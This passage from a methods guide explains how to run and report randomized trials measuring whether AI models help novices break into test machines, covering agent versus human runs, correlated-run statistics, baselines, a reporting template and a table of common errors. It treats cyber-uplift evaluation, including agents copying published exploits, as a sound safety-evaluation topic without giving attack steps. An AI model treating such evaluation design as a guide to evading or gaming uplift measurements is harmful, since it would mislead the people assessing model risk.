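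Automated runs are much cheaper than human participants, so the usual plan is to use people for the main comparison and agents for the rest. This works well if the main comparison is with search or conventional tools, where the difference may be large. If the main comparison is with an earlier open model, the team will probably need thousands of automated runs to detect any difference. It can then use human participants to study how well novices use such models in general.

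The weakness is that an agent run by researchers may do better or worse than a novice with the same model. Running the tested model with both an agent and novices gives one measurement of this gap, but the gap may differ for other models. RAND's trial and Sperisen and colleagues' follow-up don't measure it, because they used different models.

Repeated runs also contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose a team makes 100 runs on each of 20 machines, and runs on the same machine have a correlation of 0.3. The 2,000 runs are then only as informative about the overall success rate as

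2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 65

independent ones. Comparing the models machine by machine recovers some of the loss. Adding new machines helps more than adding runs.

A later team could save the cost of a control arm by testing only people using the new model and comparing their results with stored results from people who had web search and attack tools. But the participants, the web and the tools will all have changed by then. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that even the same people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with AI. A small new control group can detect only large changes, because with 30 people and a 20% success rate, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

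### What to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state their main finding in one sentence that gives the population, the AI access, the effect and its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison, the study period and the limits of the claim. If they can't, they are probably claiming too much.

Here is an invented example of a reported result: "In March 2027, 246 adults with no security training tried to break into a test machine within eight hours. Access to model M increased the share who succeeded by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6 to 16), compared with web search, ZAP, Metasploit and the earlier open model X. This result does not apply to networks with active defenders."

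The rest of the report can follow this template.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, budget, time, and how well the participants match |
| Task | Stage of the attack, the flaws, and whether public exploit code existed on the test date |
| Outcome | The primary outcome, and the smallest uplift that would matter |
| Primary baseline | Everything the control arm could use, and why this is the attacker's best feasible alternative |
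| Secondary baselines | What each one is for, and whether the team measured, estimated or assumed its result |
| Models | Exact versions, safeguards, fine-tuning, computing budget and hours of engineering for each |
| Conditions | Every difference between the arms besides the tested model |
| Participants | How many the team assigned to each arm, how many finished and how many broke the rules |
| Results | Success rates in every arm, then each difference with its confidence interval |
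| Changes to the plan | What changed after registration, when and why |
| Interests | Who paid, who supplied the models and who could stop publication |

Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, but readers can see what changed. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial had ended but before they knew which participants had used AI, and they reported the change. A cyber team that discovers a faulty test machine should likewise decide what to do about it before anyone compares the arms.

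### Common errors

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The baseline is weaker than the attacker's real alternative | The control arm lacks something free, such as Metasploit or an earlier open model |
| The model arm also has better tools, accounts or information | The two arms' lists of resources differ by more than the model |
| One side gets more attempts | The results compare success within five tries with a single run |
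| The researchers improved only one model | The methods describe fine-tuning or prompt work for the new model and none for its rivals |
| The agent copied a published exploit | Its logs show that it opened a page containing the code |
| Practice passes for uplift | Everyone worked without the model first |
| The tasks are too hard or too easy | Nearly everyone fails, or nearly everyone succeeds, in every arm |
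| The analysis leaves out people who failed | The number of participants falls from one stage of the results to the next |
| Repeated runs count as independent evidence | The confidence interval is narrow, but the study used only a few machines |
| A null result passes for proof of safety | The text reports no significant difference, while the interval includes an uplift large enough to matter |
| The team picked its baseline after seeing the results | The comparison in the abstract isn't the primary one in the registered plan |
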